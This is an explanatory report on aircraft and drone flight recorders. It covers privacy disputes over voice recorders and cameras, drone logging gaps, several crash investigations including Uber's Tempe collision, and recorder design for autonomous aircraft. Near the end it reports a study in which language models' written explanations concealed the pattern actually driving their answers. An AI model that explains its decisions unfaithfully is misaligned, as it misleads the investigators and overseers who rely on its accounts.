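Many pilots feared that 25-hour cockpit voice recorders would make misuse more likely. The FAA received 114 comments on its proposal, and 37 commenters raised privacy concerns. Several unions feared that someone would release recordings without permission. The Independent Pilots Association, which represents pilots at UPS, added that other countries already use cockpit recordings in criminal cases, contrary to Annex 13.

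Some pilots also objected that a longer recording would include earlier flights unrelated to the event. A two-hour recording often covers only part of one flight, but if an airliner is powered for 12 hours a day, a 25-hour recording covers about two days and perhaps several crews.

The Teamsters union and four individuals argued that crews would speak less freely if employers might hear and misunderstand them. This could affect safety, because airlines train junior pilots to question a captain's decisions aloud. The effect would be hard to measure, though, because researchers would have to compare ordinary cockpit conversations, which pilots don't want anyone to hear. Crews have also worked with two-hour recorders for years, so the question is how much more guarded the extra 23 hours would make them.

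The FAA replied that its rules bar it from using these recordings to fine pilots or take action against their licences. It knew of no reports that it had misused a recording or disclosed one without authorisation. It also said the investigative value outweighed the privacy concerns about recordings under its control.

After an investigation, the FAA returns the recorder to its owner or operator, and it stated that it "does not control or regulate the use" of the data from then on. It told pilots to take concerns about how employers might use the data to the operators. Some union contracts limit how an airline may use recordings, but pilots without such a contract have less protection.

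The May 2024 law that required 25-hour recorders also directed the FAA to update its rules against unauthorised disclosure. However, federal agencies may use recordings in criminal investigations, according to The Air Current, so the law doesn't remove the fear of prosecution.

### How fear of punishment weakens the evidence

People who expect a recording to harm them can prevent it from being made. The FAA's advisory committee knew of operators that had the equipment and resources to record flight data but refused because they feared liability. The committee considered this worse in many respects than being unable to record.

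A crew can also disable a recorder by pulling its circuit breaker. In a 2015 letter, the NTSB discussed the need to protect recorders from deliberate and accidental deactivation. A two-hour voice recorder keeps only the latest two hours of sound, so a crew that wants to hide an event may only have to delay reporting it until the recording has been overwritten.

Missing recordings can bias the remaining evidence. Suppose crews make a serious mistake on 100 of 1,000 flights, and half of those crews get rid of the recording, while all other crews keep theirs. Investigators would find the mistake on 50 of 950 recordings, or about 5 percent, although the true rate was 10 percent. They would also know least about the most frightened crews, who may have made the worst mistakes.

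Longer recordings and tamper-resistant equipment reduce the need for cooperation, which is a strong argument for both. But neither can make a pilot voice a doubt during the flight or explain a decision honestly afterwards. Punishment also gives people a reason to dispute a recording. If a captain could lose their job over an unclear word, the captain and the employer may each argue for the interpretation that helps them.

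Complete immunity would be a mistake too, because it would protect someone who crashed an aircraft deliberately. A sensible rule would keep recordings of honest mistakes out of disciplinary cases but let a court release evidence of deliberate harm, though pilots would still need to trust the court to tell the two apart.

### What cockpit cameras would add

In April 2000, NTSB chairman Jim Hall asked the FAA to require crash-protected cockpit cameras on airliners by 2005. He cited five investigations that would have benefited, including those of EgyptAir flight 990 and SilkAir flight 185. A camera might have shown who moved the controls on the EgyptAir flight, though it would have helped with SilkAir only if it had kept running after the other recorders stopped. The same question arose about the fuel switches on Air India flight 171.

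According to Air Freight News, the NTSB could not conclusively determine what the captain had done or what the displays had shown in the 2019 Atlas Air crash near Houston, and said a well-placed camera could have helped. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation A03-08* (2026) describes a test, begun in 2005, in which NTSB staff used video from an FAA aircraft to derive more than 50 parameters equivalent to those on an FDR. The test also revealed weaknesses that the FAA wanted to resolve before requiring cameras.

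The best evidence that recordings can help prevent accidents comes from helicopters. For decades, investigators could not establish why some Robinson helicopters broke up in flight, and people disagreed over whether the design or the pilots were to blame. In June 2025, the ATSB published its report on a Robinson R66 that had broken up in turbulence over New South Wales. Using cockpit video and flight data, it found that both the pilot's actions and the helicopter's design had contributed. The Air Current reported that Robinson began revising its guidance to pilots as a result.

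### The case against cameras

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, argues that airlines should spend money on better flight data and on equipment that prevents accidents rather than on cockpit cameras. It also warns that investigators may misinterpret video. The FAA's advisory committee gave an example: video may not show whether a pilot is pushing a rudder pedal or the pedal is moving by itself. This is a good reason to add force sensors, which would have helped in the 737 rudder cases. It doesn't justify leaving out the camera, which could show who was pushing a pedal when the sensors recorded a force.

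ALPA's concern about misuse is stronger. The committee listed several cockpit recordings that had reached the media despite Annex 13, including the one from Germanwings flight 9525. Video of a crew's last moments would be more distressing than audio and would probably attract even more interest. The committee therefore opposed requiring cameras in airliners until pilots had better legal protection.

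The same committee recommended requiring cameras in all charter helicopters. Its reasons included evaluating crews regularly and deterring them from breaking rules, which are among the uses that airline pilots fear. The recommendation also conflicts with the committee's opposition to cameras, which covered charter flights as well as airlines. Separate working groups drafted the two recommendations, and the members included unions, operators and manufacturers, so the report reads more like a negotiated settlement than a consistent view of the value of cameras.

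If the FAA does require cameras in airliners, the committee wants them to face forwards, with no views that identify the crew. A camera behind the pilots could film the instruments and the pilots' hands without showing their faces. This would make leaked footage less intrusive, but it would not hide who was flying from investigators and employers, who already know who sat in each seat.

The committee preferred to record the images on the cockpit displays and the use of switches and buttons. This would have shown investigators the right-hand airspeed on Air France flight 447, which they had to reconstruct. On Air India flight 171, it would have shown that a switch had changed but not who moved it. Screen capture is therefore a good compromise when investigators need to know what the pilots saw, but it can't replace a camera for establishing their actions.

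### The position in 2026

For years, the FAA told the NTSB that it had found no compelling evidence for requiring cameras. In 2020, it cited privacy and security instead. In June 2023, a bill in the US House of Representatives included a requirement for 25-hour video recorders in airliners, but the requirement was gone by July. The Air Current attributes its removal to pressure from pilots' unions.

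In March 2026, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada closed its recommendation for cameras, which it had issued after the Swissair flight 111 crash. It found that the technology was mature but that no major aviation authority required cameras in airliners. It still believed they would substantially improve investigations, but it thought further progress unlikely and rated the remaining risk as low, because investigators have other recorded data.

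The debate over cockpit video recorders resumed on 30 September 2026, when a flydubai co-pilot attacked the captain with an axe on a flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv, allegedly in an attempt to crash the aircraft. *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack* (Payne and Plucinska, 2026) reported that the Boeing 737 fell 16,000 feet in 30 seconds. *Flydubai incident renews debate over cockpit video recorders* (Bloomberg, 2026) put the drop at more than 14,000 feet in less than 30 seconds. The flight data should show how far the aircraft fell, and the cockpit audio may show when the attack began. A camera could have shown who was holding the controls during the fall, but it would also have filmed the attack, and flydubai would have had to keep the footage from leaking.

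## What drones and highly automated aircraft record today

A small drone may record its own motion in finer detail than an airliner does, but it usually stores the data on an ordinary memory card. Investigators may need the manufacturer's help to decode the data, and the manufacturer's own design is often under investigation.

### What the logs contain

A drone's main log comes from its flight controller, the computer that keeps it stable and steers it. The controller already reads the motion sensors and satellite receiver many times a second, so storing the readings takes little extra equipment. The log usually also includes the commands sent to each motor, the battery voltage, the flight mode and any warnings. Small drones store sensor data about 200 times a second, according to ASSURE's *A55 Identify Flight Recorder Requirements for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration* (2024),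 a study by three American universities for the FAA. For comparison, the FDR on American Airlines flight 587 stored the rudder position twice a second.

Some logged values are calculated rather than measured directly. A flight controller may combine heights from a satellite receiver, an air-pressure sensor and a laser into one estimate, and use it to control the aircraft. If the log stores only the estimate, investigators may find that the height was wrong but be unable to tell which sensor caused the error.

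The ground station can store the remote pilot's inputs, the data the drone sent and sometimes video. These recordings survive if the drone burns or sinks, but they include only the drone data that the radio link delivered. A gap in that data could mean that either the drone or the link failed. ASSURE therefore recommended that an autonomous drone and the traffic-management systems it communicates with both record their exchanges.

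Comparing the drone's log with the ground station's can also show how long a command took to arrive, but only if their clocks agree. Suppose the ground station sends a command at 100.00 seconds. The drone, on its own clock, logs it at 40.30 and replies at 40.32, and the reply reaches the ground station at 100.42. The two messages spent a total of 0.40 seconds in transit. If each took 0.20 seconds, the clocks differ by 59.90 seconds. But the command could have taken 0.35 seconds and the reply 0.05, and the logs would look the same. Recording satellite time in both logs would remove the ambiguity.

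A drone's logs and video together can be enough to check its pilot's account. In August 2018, a drone collided with a hot-air balloon carrying three people at Driggs, Idaho, without injuring anyone. The NTSB found that the pilot's account generally agreed with the logs and video. The drone's automatic tracking had occasionally lost its target, but the agency found no fault relevant to the flight.

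### A memory card in place of a protected recorder

All 15 popular drones listed by ASSURE, which weigh between 249 grams and 3.7 kilograms, record on a microSD card. The card sits in a socket that does not protect it from impact or fire. Some models can fly without a card. The table compares the cards' ratings with the standards for flight recorders fixed to the aircraft.

| Hazard | Airliner recorder | Lightweight recorder | MicroSD card |
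|---|---|---|---|
| Impact shock | 3,400 g for 6.5 milliseconds | 1,000 g for 5 milliseconds | 1,500 g for 0.5 milliseconds |
| Crushing, for five minutes | 22 kilonewtons | 4.5 kilonewtons | No rating |
| Fierce fire | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | No rating |
| Lower heat | 260°C for ten hours | No requirement | Up to 85°C |
| Water pressure | About 6,000 metres deep for 30 days | No requirement | 1 metre deep for 72 hours |

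The card's shock test has a higher peak acceleration than the lightweight recorder's, but it is ten times shorter. The half-sine calculation that gave a change in speed of 138 metres a second for the airliner recorder gives 31 for the lightweight recorder and less than 5 for the card, which is like stopping abruptly after a fall of just over a metre.

Drone crashes can be much harsher. The researchers simulated 41 crashes of three small drones into aircraft, cars, people, walls, water and the ground. In 33 of them, the acceleration at the card exceeded 1,500 g over half a millisecond, and the highest value was 17,500 g. The researchers did not test real cards at those accelerations, so the simulations don't show whether the cards would have failed.

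Their physical tests were slower, and the cards did better than their ratings suggest. Cards from two manufacturers stayed readable after half an hour at 150°C and ten minutes at 200°C. Nine out of ten cards from each manufacturer survived being squeezed between flat plates, with loads of up to 1.4 tonnes for one make and 1.7 tonnes for the other. But a rounded tip pressing with the weight of 16 kilograms ruined some cards. The highest load in the simulated crashes was equivalent to about 93 kilograms, so a card's survival may depend on whether something narrow presses against it. The failed cards showed no visible damage, so investigators should try again if a card looks intact but the first attempt to read it fails.

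Unprotected devices often survive crashes. According to a report published by the FAA, many accident reports on light aircraft describe data from equipment that was not hardened against a crash. But such reports are an incomplete record of how often these devices survive, because investigators have less to write about a device that yielded no data.

### Who can decode the data

Investigators need a description of the data format to read a drone's log, just as they need a data frame layout to read an FDR. An airline should have a copy of the FDR layout, but drone makers have no common file format, and some encode their logs. A software update may also change what a field means, so investigators need the description for the software version the drone was running on that flight.

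Manufacturers can choose whether to keep their log formats private. PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source flight controllers, write logs that describe their own fields, and their source code is public. Third-party services also process logs on a large scale. AirData (2026), which sells such a service, counted 65 million flights by more than 850,000 drones. But software that can read logs from routine flights may not decode the internal fault codes that matter after a crash.

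Investigators can check some of a manufacturer's decoding themselves, for example by comparing a decoded speed with satellite positions or a decoded height with radar. They can't check a status code that means "landing detected" this way, because nothing outside the drone measures whether its software detected a landing. To check it, they need the source code or a test that makes the same software produce that status code.

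### Recording rules in December 2026

ICAO's Annex 13 covers accidents to unmanned aircraft if the aircraft or its operation has official approval. ICAO's new operating standards for remotely piloted aircraft, Part IV of Annex 6, became applicable in late November 2026. They cover certified aircraft that fly internationally, so national rules govern small delivery drones.

In the United States, small drones that stay within the operator's sight do not have to carry a flight recorder. Most registered drones must broadcast their identity, position and speed about once a second, but nobody has to store this data. After a reportable accident, the operator must preserve any recordings, and the NTSB can demand them. A drone crash counts as an accident if someone dies or is seriously hurt, or if a drone with an airworthiness approval suffers substantial damage.

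In August 2025, the FAA published a proposed rule, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. On 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline, the White House was still reviewing the final version (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). The proposal includes record keeping and reporting (FAA, *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)*, 2025). *Privacy Safeguards and the FAA's New Logging Rules* (Drone Industry Review, 2025) lists the proposed records as times, start and end points, the aircraft's identity, the type of operation, the crew and possibly the cargo. Those records would show who was responsible for a flight but not why a motor stopped. Privacy advocates fear that they could allow long-term tracking or excessive access by the police.

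The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones in some airspace. If one of these aircraft hit a drone, there would be no ADS-B track of the crewed aircraft, and the drone's detection log could be the best evidence of where that aircraft had been.

Piloted air taxis fall under different rules, which the FAA issued in October 2024 for aircraft that take off vertically and then fly on wings. An air taxi with one pilot and four passengers would fall below the FAA's ten-seat threshold for an FDR. It would not need a CVR either, because the FAA generally requires one on charter flights only if the aircraft has at least six passenger seats and needs two pilots. It would probably still log far more data than an older charter aircraft, because its flight computers need the data anyway, but the operator could decide what to keep.

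The European Union sorts drone flights by risk. Operators of low-risk flights within sight have no general duty to record flight data. Operators of riskier flights, including most beyond their sight, must keep information about their operations for at least three years and let the national aviation authority inspect it. This information must include unusual technical or operational events and anything else that their authorisation specifies. A written entry about an event cannot replace sensor readings, although it is kept for much longer than the 25 hours of data that an FDR must hold.

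### The Joby prototype

On 16 February 2022, the American air-taxi company Joby lost a prototype during a remotely piloted test over California. Nobody was on board the five-seat aircraft. It was diving at 181 knots when a blade broke off the inner propeller on the right wing and hit the propeller next to it. More of the six propellers then came off, and the aircraft broke up.

According to the NTSB narrative reproduced in RecallCheck's *JOBY AERO INC JAS4-2*, three Joby-built recorders yielded data, but only one had a full set for the accident. A separate test unit that would have provided vibration and strain measurements did not survive. The ground station and a chase aircraft also recorded video.

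The flight data that survived Joby's 2022 eVTOL crash showed a propeller's vibration growing rapidly and the computer commanding a normal blade angle for cruise. Video from a 360-degree cockpit camera showed that some blades were at a steeper angle than commanded. The crash had corrupted the camera's files, but the NTSB's laboratory recovered them. Scerri (2024), in *Lessons learned from Joby's 2022 eVTOL accident*, called the recovery fortuitous because the camera was not designed to survive a crash. He suggested sending such video to the ground during the flight.

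The fault developed quickly. The blade was near the two o'clock position about 0.07 seconds before it came off, and it turned 210 degrees anticlockwise before failing near seven o'clock. That is about 500 revolutions a minute. A camera taking 30 frames a second would have captured only two or three images in that time, so the evidence for the steep blade may come from very few frames.

Recording the actuator's true position might not have revealed the problem. One actuator set the angle of all five blades through a mechanical linkage, but some blades on the same propeller were steeper than others. Investigators would have needed a sensor on each blade, or a camera.

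Joby did much of the analysis itself. Its engineers estimated the blade angles frame by frame, compared the accident with earlier flights, and took the propeller unit apart while NTSB and FAA representatives watched. The NTSB released a video study, a laboratory report and an analysis of the recorded data, according to Airport Technology's *Joby prototype crash caused by loss of propeller blade*. Others could therefore check the blade angles fairly well. Checking the explanation that airflow at speeds beyond the design limit had set off the vibration would be much harder, because it requires a detailed model of the aircraft.

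On the earlier flights, the tilt mechanism of the propeller that failed had consistently worked harder than the matching mechanism on the left wing. Software that compared the two could have flagged the difference before the dive. Scerri noted that the dive came only about 90 seconds after the previous test, which may not have given engineers enough time to review the data in between.

### Commands without positions

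On 19 March 2025, a Tekever AR3 drone had been flying for 19 minutes at Aberporth in Wales when it suddenly pitched down, banked sharply and hit the ground. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported that the manufacturer blamed the failure of a servo, a small motor that moves a control surface. The drone had recorded the commands from the ground and the demands to the servos, but not the positions the servos reached.

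If the demands were normal while the aircraft dived, the controller probably didn't command the dive. The cause could then be a failed servo, a broken linkage or a lost control surface, but investigators can't tell which from the log alone. The manufacturer's conclusion is plausible, but they would need the wreckage to confirm it. The FAA's 1997 rule addressed this gap for airliners by requiring recorders to capture both control inputs and surface positions. On a small drone, a servo that reports its own position could fill the gap at little cost.

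Two of the British Army's large Watchkeeper drones crashed into Cardigan Bay seven weeks apart in early 2017. The first was testing de-icing equipment, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 200762*. The second was 20 minutes into a training flight, and the inquiry blamed a computer failure, with inadequate training as a contributing factor, according to Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds*.

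The military inquiries found shortcomings in the flight-control system. Janes reported that Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised both the manufacturer, Thales, and the Ministry of Defence for not fully understanding how Watchkeeper worked and not making full use of its data. The authority is part of the ministry, so it was independent of Thales but not fully independent of the operator. Felton's criticism suggests that more logging would have achieved little unless the ministry also had people who could interpret the data.

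### Amazon's delivery drones

On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone on a test flight in Oregon dropped a package, climbed to 217 feet and cut the power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. The NTSB investigation found that both drones' lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, had misread the altitude, according to DroneXL's *Why Amazon MK30 Drones Crashed* (2025). The software then shut down the propellers, presumably because it treated the drones as landed.

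A fall from 217 feet takes about 3.7 seconds without air resistance. A recorder that sampled once a second would have captured three or four readings in that time, while a log at 200 readings a second would have more than 700. The decisive readings came before the fall, when the lidar height stopped matching the real height. Investigators can check a false lidar height against satellite and pressure readings without trusting the manufacturer, but they need the manufacturer to explain why the software acted on it.

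Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that Amazon declined to describe how its drones' altitude sensing worked, but said it now used several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident. The FAA approved the changes in March 2025. Without that description, outsiders can't judge whether rain or dust might mislead several of those sensors at once, as ice did on Air France flight 447.

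Another MK30 was substantially damaged in Oregon in February 2025, during a test of whether it could land safely with something in the way. Staff had put a cart in the delivery area and flown another drone overhead. The analysis in the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) begins with the operator's account of the test. An operator's account may be adequate for a crash in which nobody was hurt, but it gives less assurance than an independent reading of the logs.

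On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit a crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* gives the logged path of one. That drone left the delivery centre at 09:47:24, turned east at 09:48:08 and stayed on that heading until the data stopped at 09:49:03. At that point it was about 200 feet above the ground and 150 feet west of the crane.

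At 50 knots, the drone would have covered those 150 feet in less than two seconds. The log may be missing the last moments of the flight, or the crane's arm may have extended towards the drone from the location investigators used for the crane. A survey of the crane could settle this. The more important question is whether the drone detected the crane, which the published path doesn't show. To find out, investigators would need data from the camera or other sensors, and a record of how the software interpreted it.

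The NTSB does not investigate every such event. When an MK30 later clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, the FAA looked into it but the NTSB declined, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Minor incidents may reveal a weakness before it kills someone, but without an independent investigation, outsiders see only what the company and the regulator choose to publish.

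### An automatic emergency landing

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air 200 with two pilots and no passengers landed itself near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. This was the first time Garmin's Autoland had been used in a real emergency. Autoland can choose an airport, fly there, land and stop without a pilot's help. The system also announced over the radio, in a synthetic voice, that the pilot was incapacitated.

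The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, gave a different account. It said that the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, and that they decided to leave the system on after it activated itself because of the cabin pressure. The radio calls therefore reflected an assumption built into the system, and anyone who relied on them would have misunderstood the handover.

A log of the system's modes could show when it took control and what triggered it, but the log would look much the same whether the pilots were unconscious or had chosen to let the system fly. To find out which, investigators would need cockpit sound, a camera or, as in this case, pilots who could explain their decision.

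## Designing a recorder for an autonomous aircraft

After the King Air landed itself near Denver, its pilots could explain why they had left Autoland on. An autonomous aircraft has no pilots to ask and no cockpit conversation to record, though there may be radio calls from a remote supervisor. Software commands its control surfaces, and some commands may depend on a machine-learned model. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warned that nobody can separate such a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it.

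A conventional FDR would show when an autonomous aircraft turned left, but not whether its software had detected another aircraft, mistaken a cloud for one, or detected nothing and followed its planned route. Engineers can make the software log every detection and choice. This could give investigators information they lack when a human crew is flying, since no recorder captures what a pilot noticed.

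### What investigators would need

| What to record | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs, such as camera images and radar returns | Could the sensors pick up the other aircraft at all? |
| Detections, with position, type and confidence | Did the software find it, and how did it classify it? |
| The options the software compared, with their scores | Was there a safe option, and why did it lose? |
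| Commands, and the positions the controls reached | Did the aircraft do what the software ordered? |
| Mode changes and handovers | Was the software or a remote pilot in control? |
| Software, model and map versions | Which software should investigators test? |
| Whether the aircraft was inside its approved operating conditions | Had anyone shown that the software worked there? |

Some of these gaps have already appeared in drone crashes. The published flight path of the Amazon drone that hit a crane in Arizona doesn't show whether the drone had detected the crane, and the Tekever drone that crashed in Wales recorded commands but not servo positions.

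Recording the options the software rejected, along with their scores, would help investigators understand its choice, but designers might leave them out because the aircraft never acted on them. Suppose the software scored a left turn at 8.1 and a climb at 8.0, and the turn led to a collision that the climb would have avoided. A slightly different sensor reading could have reversed the choice, so investigators would look closely at measurement errors. If the climb had scored 2, they would look for why a safe manoeuvre scored so low.

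The aircraft should store each handover request, and the ground station should store when the request appeared on the supervisor's screen and how the supervisor responded. Otherwise investigators couldn't distinguish a supervisor who ignored a request from one who never received it.

A version number may not identify a learned model, because engineers can retrain the model without changing the program around it. A checksum of the model's stored values, often millions of numbers, would identify it reliably. The manufacturer would also have to keep a copy of every model it had flown, together with the training data.

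In its guidance on machine learning, EASA asks manufacturers to include a monitor that checks whether the inputs are within the approved operating conditions, and to record the result. The monitor should check the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. For example, an aircraft may have approval to fly over snow and to fly towards a low sun, so an approach over snow towards a low sun passes every range check. But if the training data had almost no images of that combination, nobody knows how well the software performs in it.

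EASA also wants the system to indicate a confidence level for its output, but investigators would have to check how often outputs at that level were correct. If only 700 of 1,000 detections logged at 90 percent confidence were real, a high confidence level on the accident flight would be weak evidence that the detection was right.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

Investigators used logs of this kind after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's software hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline based on the car's logs. In the table, "other" means an unknown object.

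| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
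| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The changes of classification mattered as much as the wrong labels. After each change, the software did not use the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no known movement. When an object kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to build up a history, the software predicted that it would continue along its lane.

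The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began a one-second delay that Uber called action suppression. During the delay, it held back from braking while it checked the hazard or the employee took over, but it did not alert the employee. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. Hard braking would not have prevented it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The employee took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

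The logs are detailed enough to estimate how late the car could have started braking and still stopped in time. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Within these limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. The published speeds put the Volvo about 48 metres from the impact point at 2.5 seconds and 28 metres at 1.5 seconds, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. That was about a second before action suppression began, so removing the delay alone would not have let the car stop in time.

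Slowing down might still have been enough, because Herzberg needed only a little more time to get clear. Volvo simulated its emergency braking system, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The simulated brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked ideally, so the real system might have done worse.

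A less detailed recorder could have missed the failure. If it had sampled the classification once a second, at 2.0 and 1.0 seconds before impact, both readings would have been "bicycle". It would have left out the change to "other" at 1.5 seconds, when the software planned to steer around a stationary object. A recorder that stored only fault warnings would have shown nothing wrong, because the system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

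The forward cameras' video could also have misled investigators about how early a driver could have seen Herzberg. She became visible in it only about two seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the video.

Uber supplied the data, including a playback of the final seconds. The NTSB compared the car's recorded motion with data from Volvo's control modules, and the two matched. Volvo's modules could not confirm the classifications, so the table above depends on Uber's logs. Those logs are probably reliable, since they make Uber's design look very bad, but a recorder outside the manufacturer's control would have been better.

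The employee told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the software's information. The tablet's log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes, and a camera facing her showed her looking down towards the bottom of the console, below the tablet, for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her distraction by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of the people supervising its cars among the contributing factors. The software logs could not have established these factors, so investigators also needed company records and interviews.

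### Replaying the software

A playback like the one Uber supplied displays stored results, while a replay runs the software again. If the new outputs match the logged ones, that is good evidence that investigators have the right software and inputs. They can then change one input at a time and see what difference it makes.

For an exact replay, investigators need the sensor data as the software received it, including the order and time of arrival. They also need the software, the model, the settings, the maps and any random numbers the program used. Finally, they need the starting state, because a program that tracks other aircraft depends on what it has already stored about them. If the recorder saves a snapshot of that state once a minute, investigators can start the replay shortly before the accident instead of at power-up.

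Differences in timing can make a replay differ from the flight even when both use identical images. Suppose the aircraft's computer was busy and skipped the third of four camera frames. A faster laboratory computer might process all four, which would give it an extra position for the other aircraft and a different estimate of that aircraft's speed. The recorder therefore has to log which frames the software used and when it used them.

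The order of arithmetic can also change the result. A computer using single precision keeps about seven significant digits, so it rounds 100,000,000 + 1 back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors, which often run neural networks, split a long sum among many small processors and may combine the parts in a different order each time.

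The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they matter near a threshold. If the software reports an aircraft when its score reaches 0.5, the score might be 0.5000001 in one run and 0.4999999 in the next, so the software would report the aircraft only in the first run. In a design like Uber's, which discarded an object's tracking history when its label changed, one such difference could alter the predicted path for several frames.

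An AI model that doesn't change in flight gives the same output if the computer does the same arithmetic on the same inputs in the same order. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of its working group on AI, overstates the problem for such a model when it attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. To make a replay match the flight, engineers can keep the sums in a fixed order, which usually slows the computer, and record the timing and random numbers. If that makes the computer too slow, they can run the replay many times and report how often the error returns.

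Manufacturers should test replay long before a crash. They can record ordinary flights, replay them and compare the outputs frame by frame. The tests should include flights with heavy computer load, when dropped frames are most likely. Testers should also cut the power without warning and replay what remains in the protected memory, because a crash may destroy any data still in an ordinary memory chip.

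A reasonable target would be 300 varied flights without an unexplained mismatch. If replay failed on 1 percent of flights, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A team from outside the company should run some of the tests using only the documents and tools that investigators would receive. That would show whether replay depends on help from an engineer who might have left by the time of an accident.

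### From a reproduced error to an explanation

If the software misses the same aircraft in a replay that it missed in flight, the error is repeatable, but investigators still don't know why it happened. The aircraft may have been too small in the image, or its colour may have matched the cloud behind it. Perhaps the training images included few aircraft seen from that angle. Investigators could enlarge the aircraft, rotate it or change the background, and replay each version. If the software detects the aircraft only when the background changes, they have a much better explanation, which they can test on images from other flights.

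Investigators would still need to ask why the manufacturer's tests missed the weakness and why the regulator accepted those tests. The answers are in design records and emails, as they were for MCAS on the 737 MAX.

Replaying recorded data is also limited as a test of a proposed fix. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). Replay can show when the new software detects her, because the car follows its recorded path until it brakes. After that, the recorded images no longer match the car's position. Engineers then need a simulation to generate new images, and they have to check that the simulation is realistic.

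Some tools are meant to show why a neural network gave a particular output. EASA mentions saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the result. But when the computer scientist Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained networks' values with random ones in 2018, some popular methods still produced similar maps. If a map highlights the wing of the other aircraft, it may therefore show little more than the edges in the picture, and an investigator can't conclude from it alone that the network recognised the aircraft. Investigators can check the map by covering the highlighted area and replaying the frame.

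An aircraft that uses a language model might explain a manoeuvre in words, such as "turned left to avoid traffic on the right". Investigators should treat this explanation as a claim, as they treated the Uber employee's statement about the tablet. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their written explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

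Investigators could check an explanation such as "turned left to avoid traffic" by removing the traffic from the recorded sensor data and replaying the decision. If the software still turned left, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. The recorder should therefore store generated explanations separately from measurements and label them clearly. They may still be useful for deciding what to test first and for showing what a remote supervisor was told.

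### How much camera data to keep

Replay needs sensor data, and cameras produce far more of it than the other systems on a conventional recorder. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 2.07 million pixels, and each takes three bytes without compression. At 30 images a second:

1920 × 1080 × 3 × 30 = about 187 megabytes a second

Over 25 hours, one camera would produce about 17 terabytes, more than 100,000 times as much as a modern FDR stores in that period. Uber's test car had eleven cameras in its driving system alone. The table compares ways to reduce the total, using illustrative assumptions.

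| Method | Data from one camera | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 17 terabytes in 25 hours | Nothing the camera supplied |
| Exact compression to half the size | 8.4 terabytes in 25 hours | Nothing, but it needs more computing |
| Ordinary video compression at 8 megabits a second | 90 gigabytes in 25 hours | Fine detail and exact replay |
| 90 uncompressed seconds around each event | 17 gigabytes per event | Everything outside the events |
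| Detections only: 50 objects, 100 bytes each, 30 times a second | 13.5 gigabytes in 25 hours | Everything the software missed, and replay of the detector |

Ordinary video compression discards detail that people are unlikely to notice, and a distant aircraft may consist only of such detail. If the camera's view is 60 degrees wide, each pixel covers about 1.8 metres at a distance of three kilometres. A light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan, seen head-on, would be about six pixels wide, and its fuselage about one pixel high. Compression could blur it into the sky, and investigators might then wrongly conclude that the camera could not have seen it.

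Another option is to store the smaller image that the network receives. If the software shrinks each frame to 640 by 360 pixels, storing those frames uncompressed takes one-ninth of the space, or about 1.9 terabytes. Investigators could rerun the network on exactly the images it received, but they couldn't tell whether the aircraft had been clear in the original image and lost when the software shrank it.

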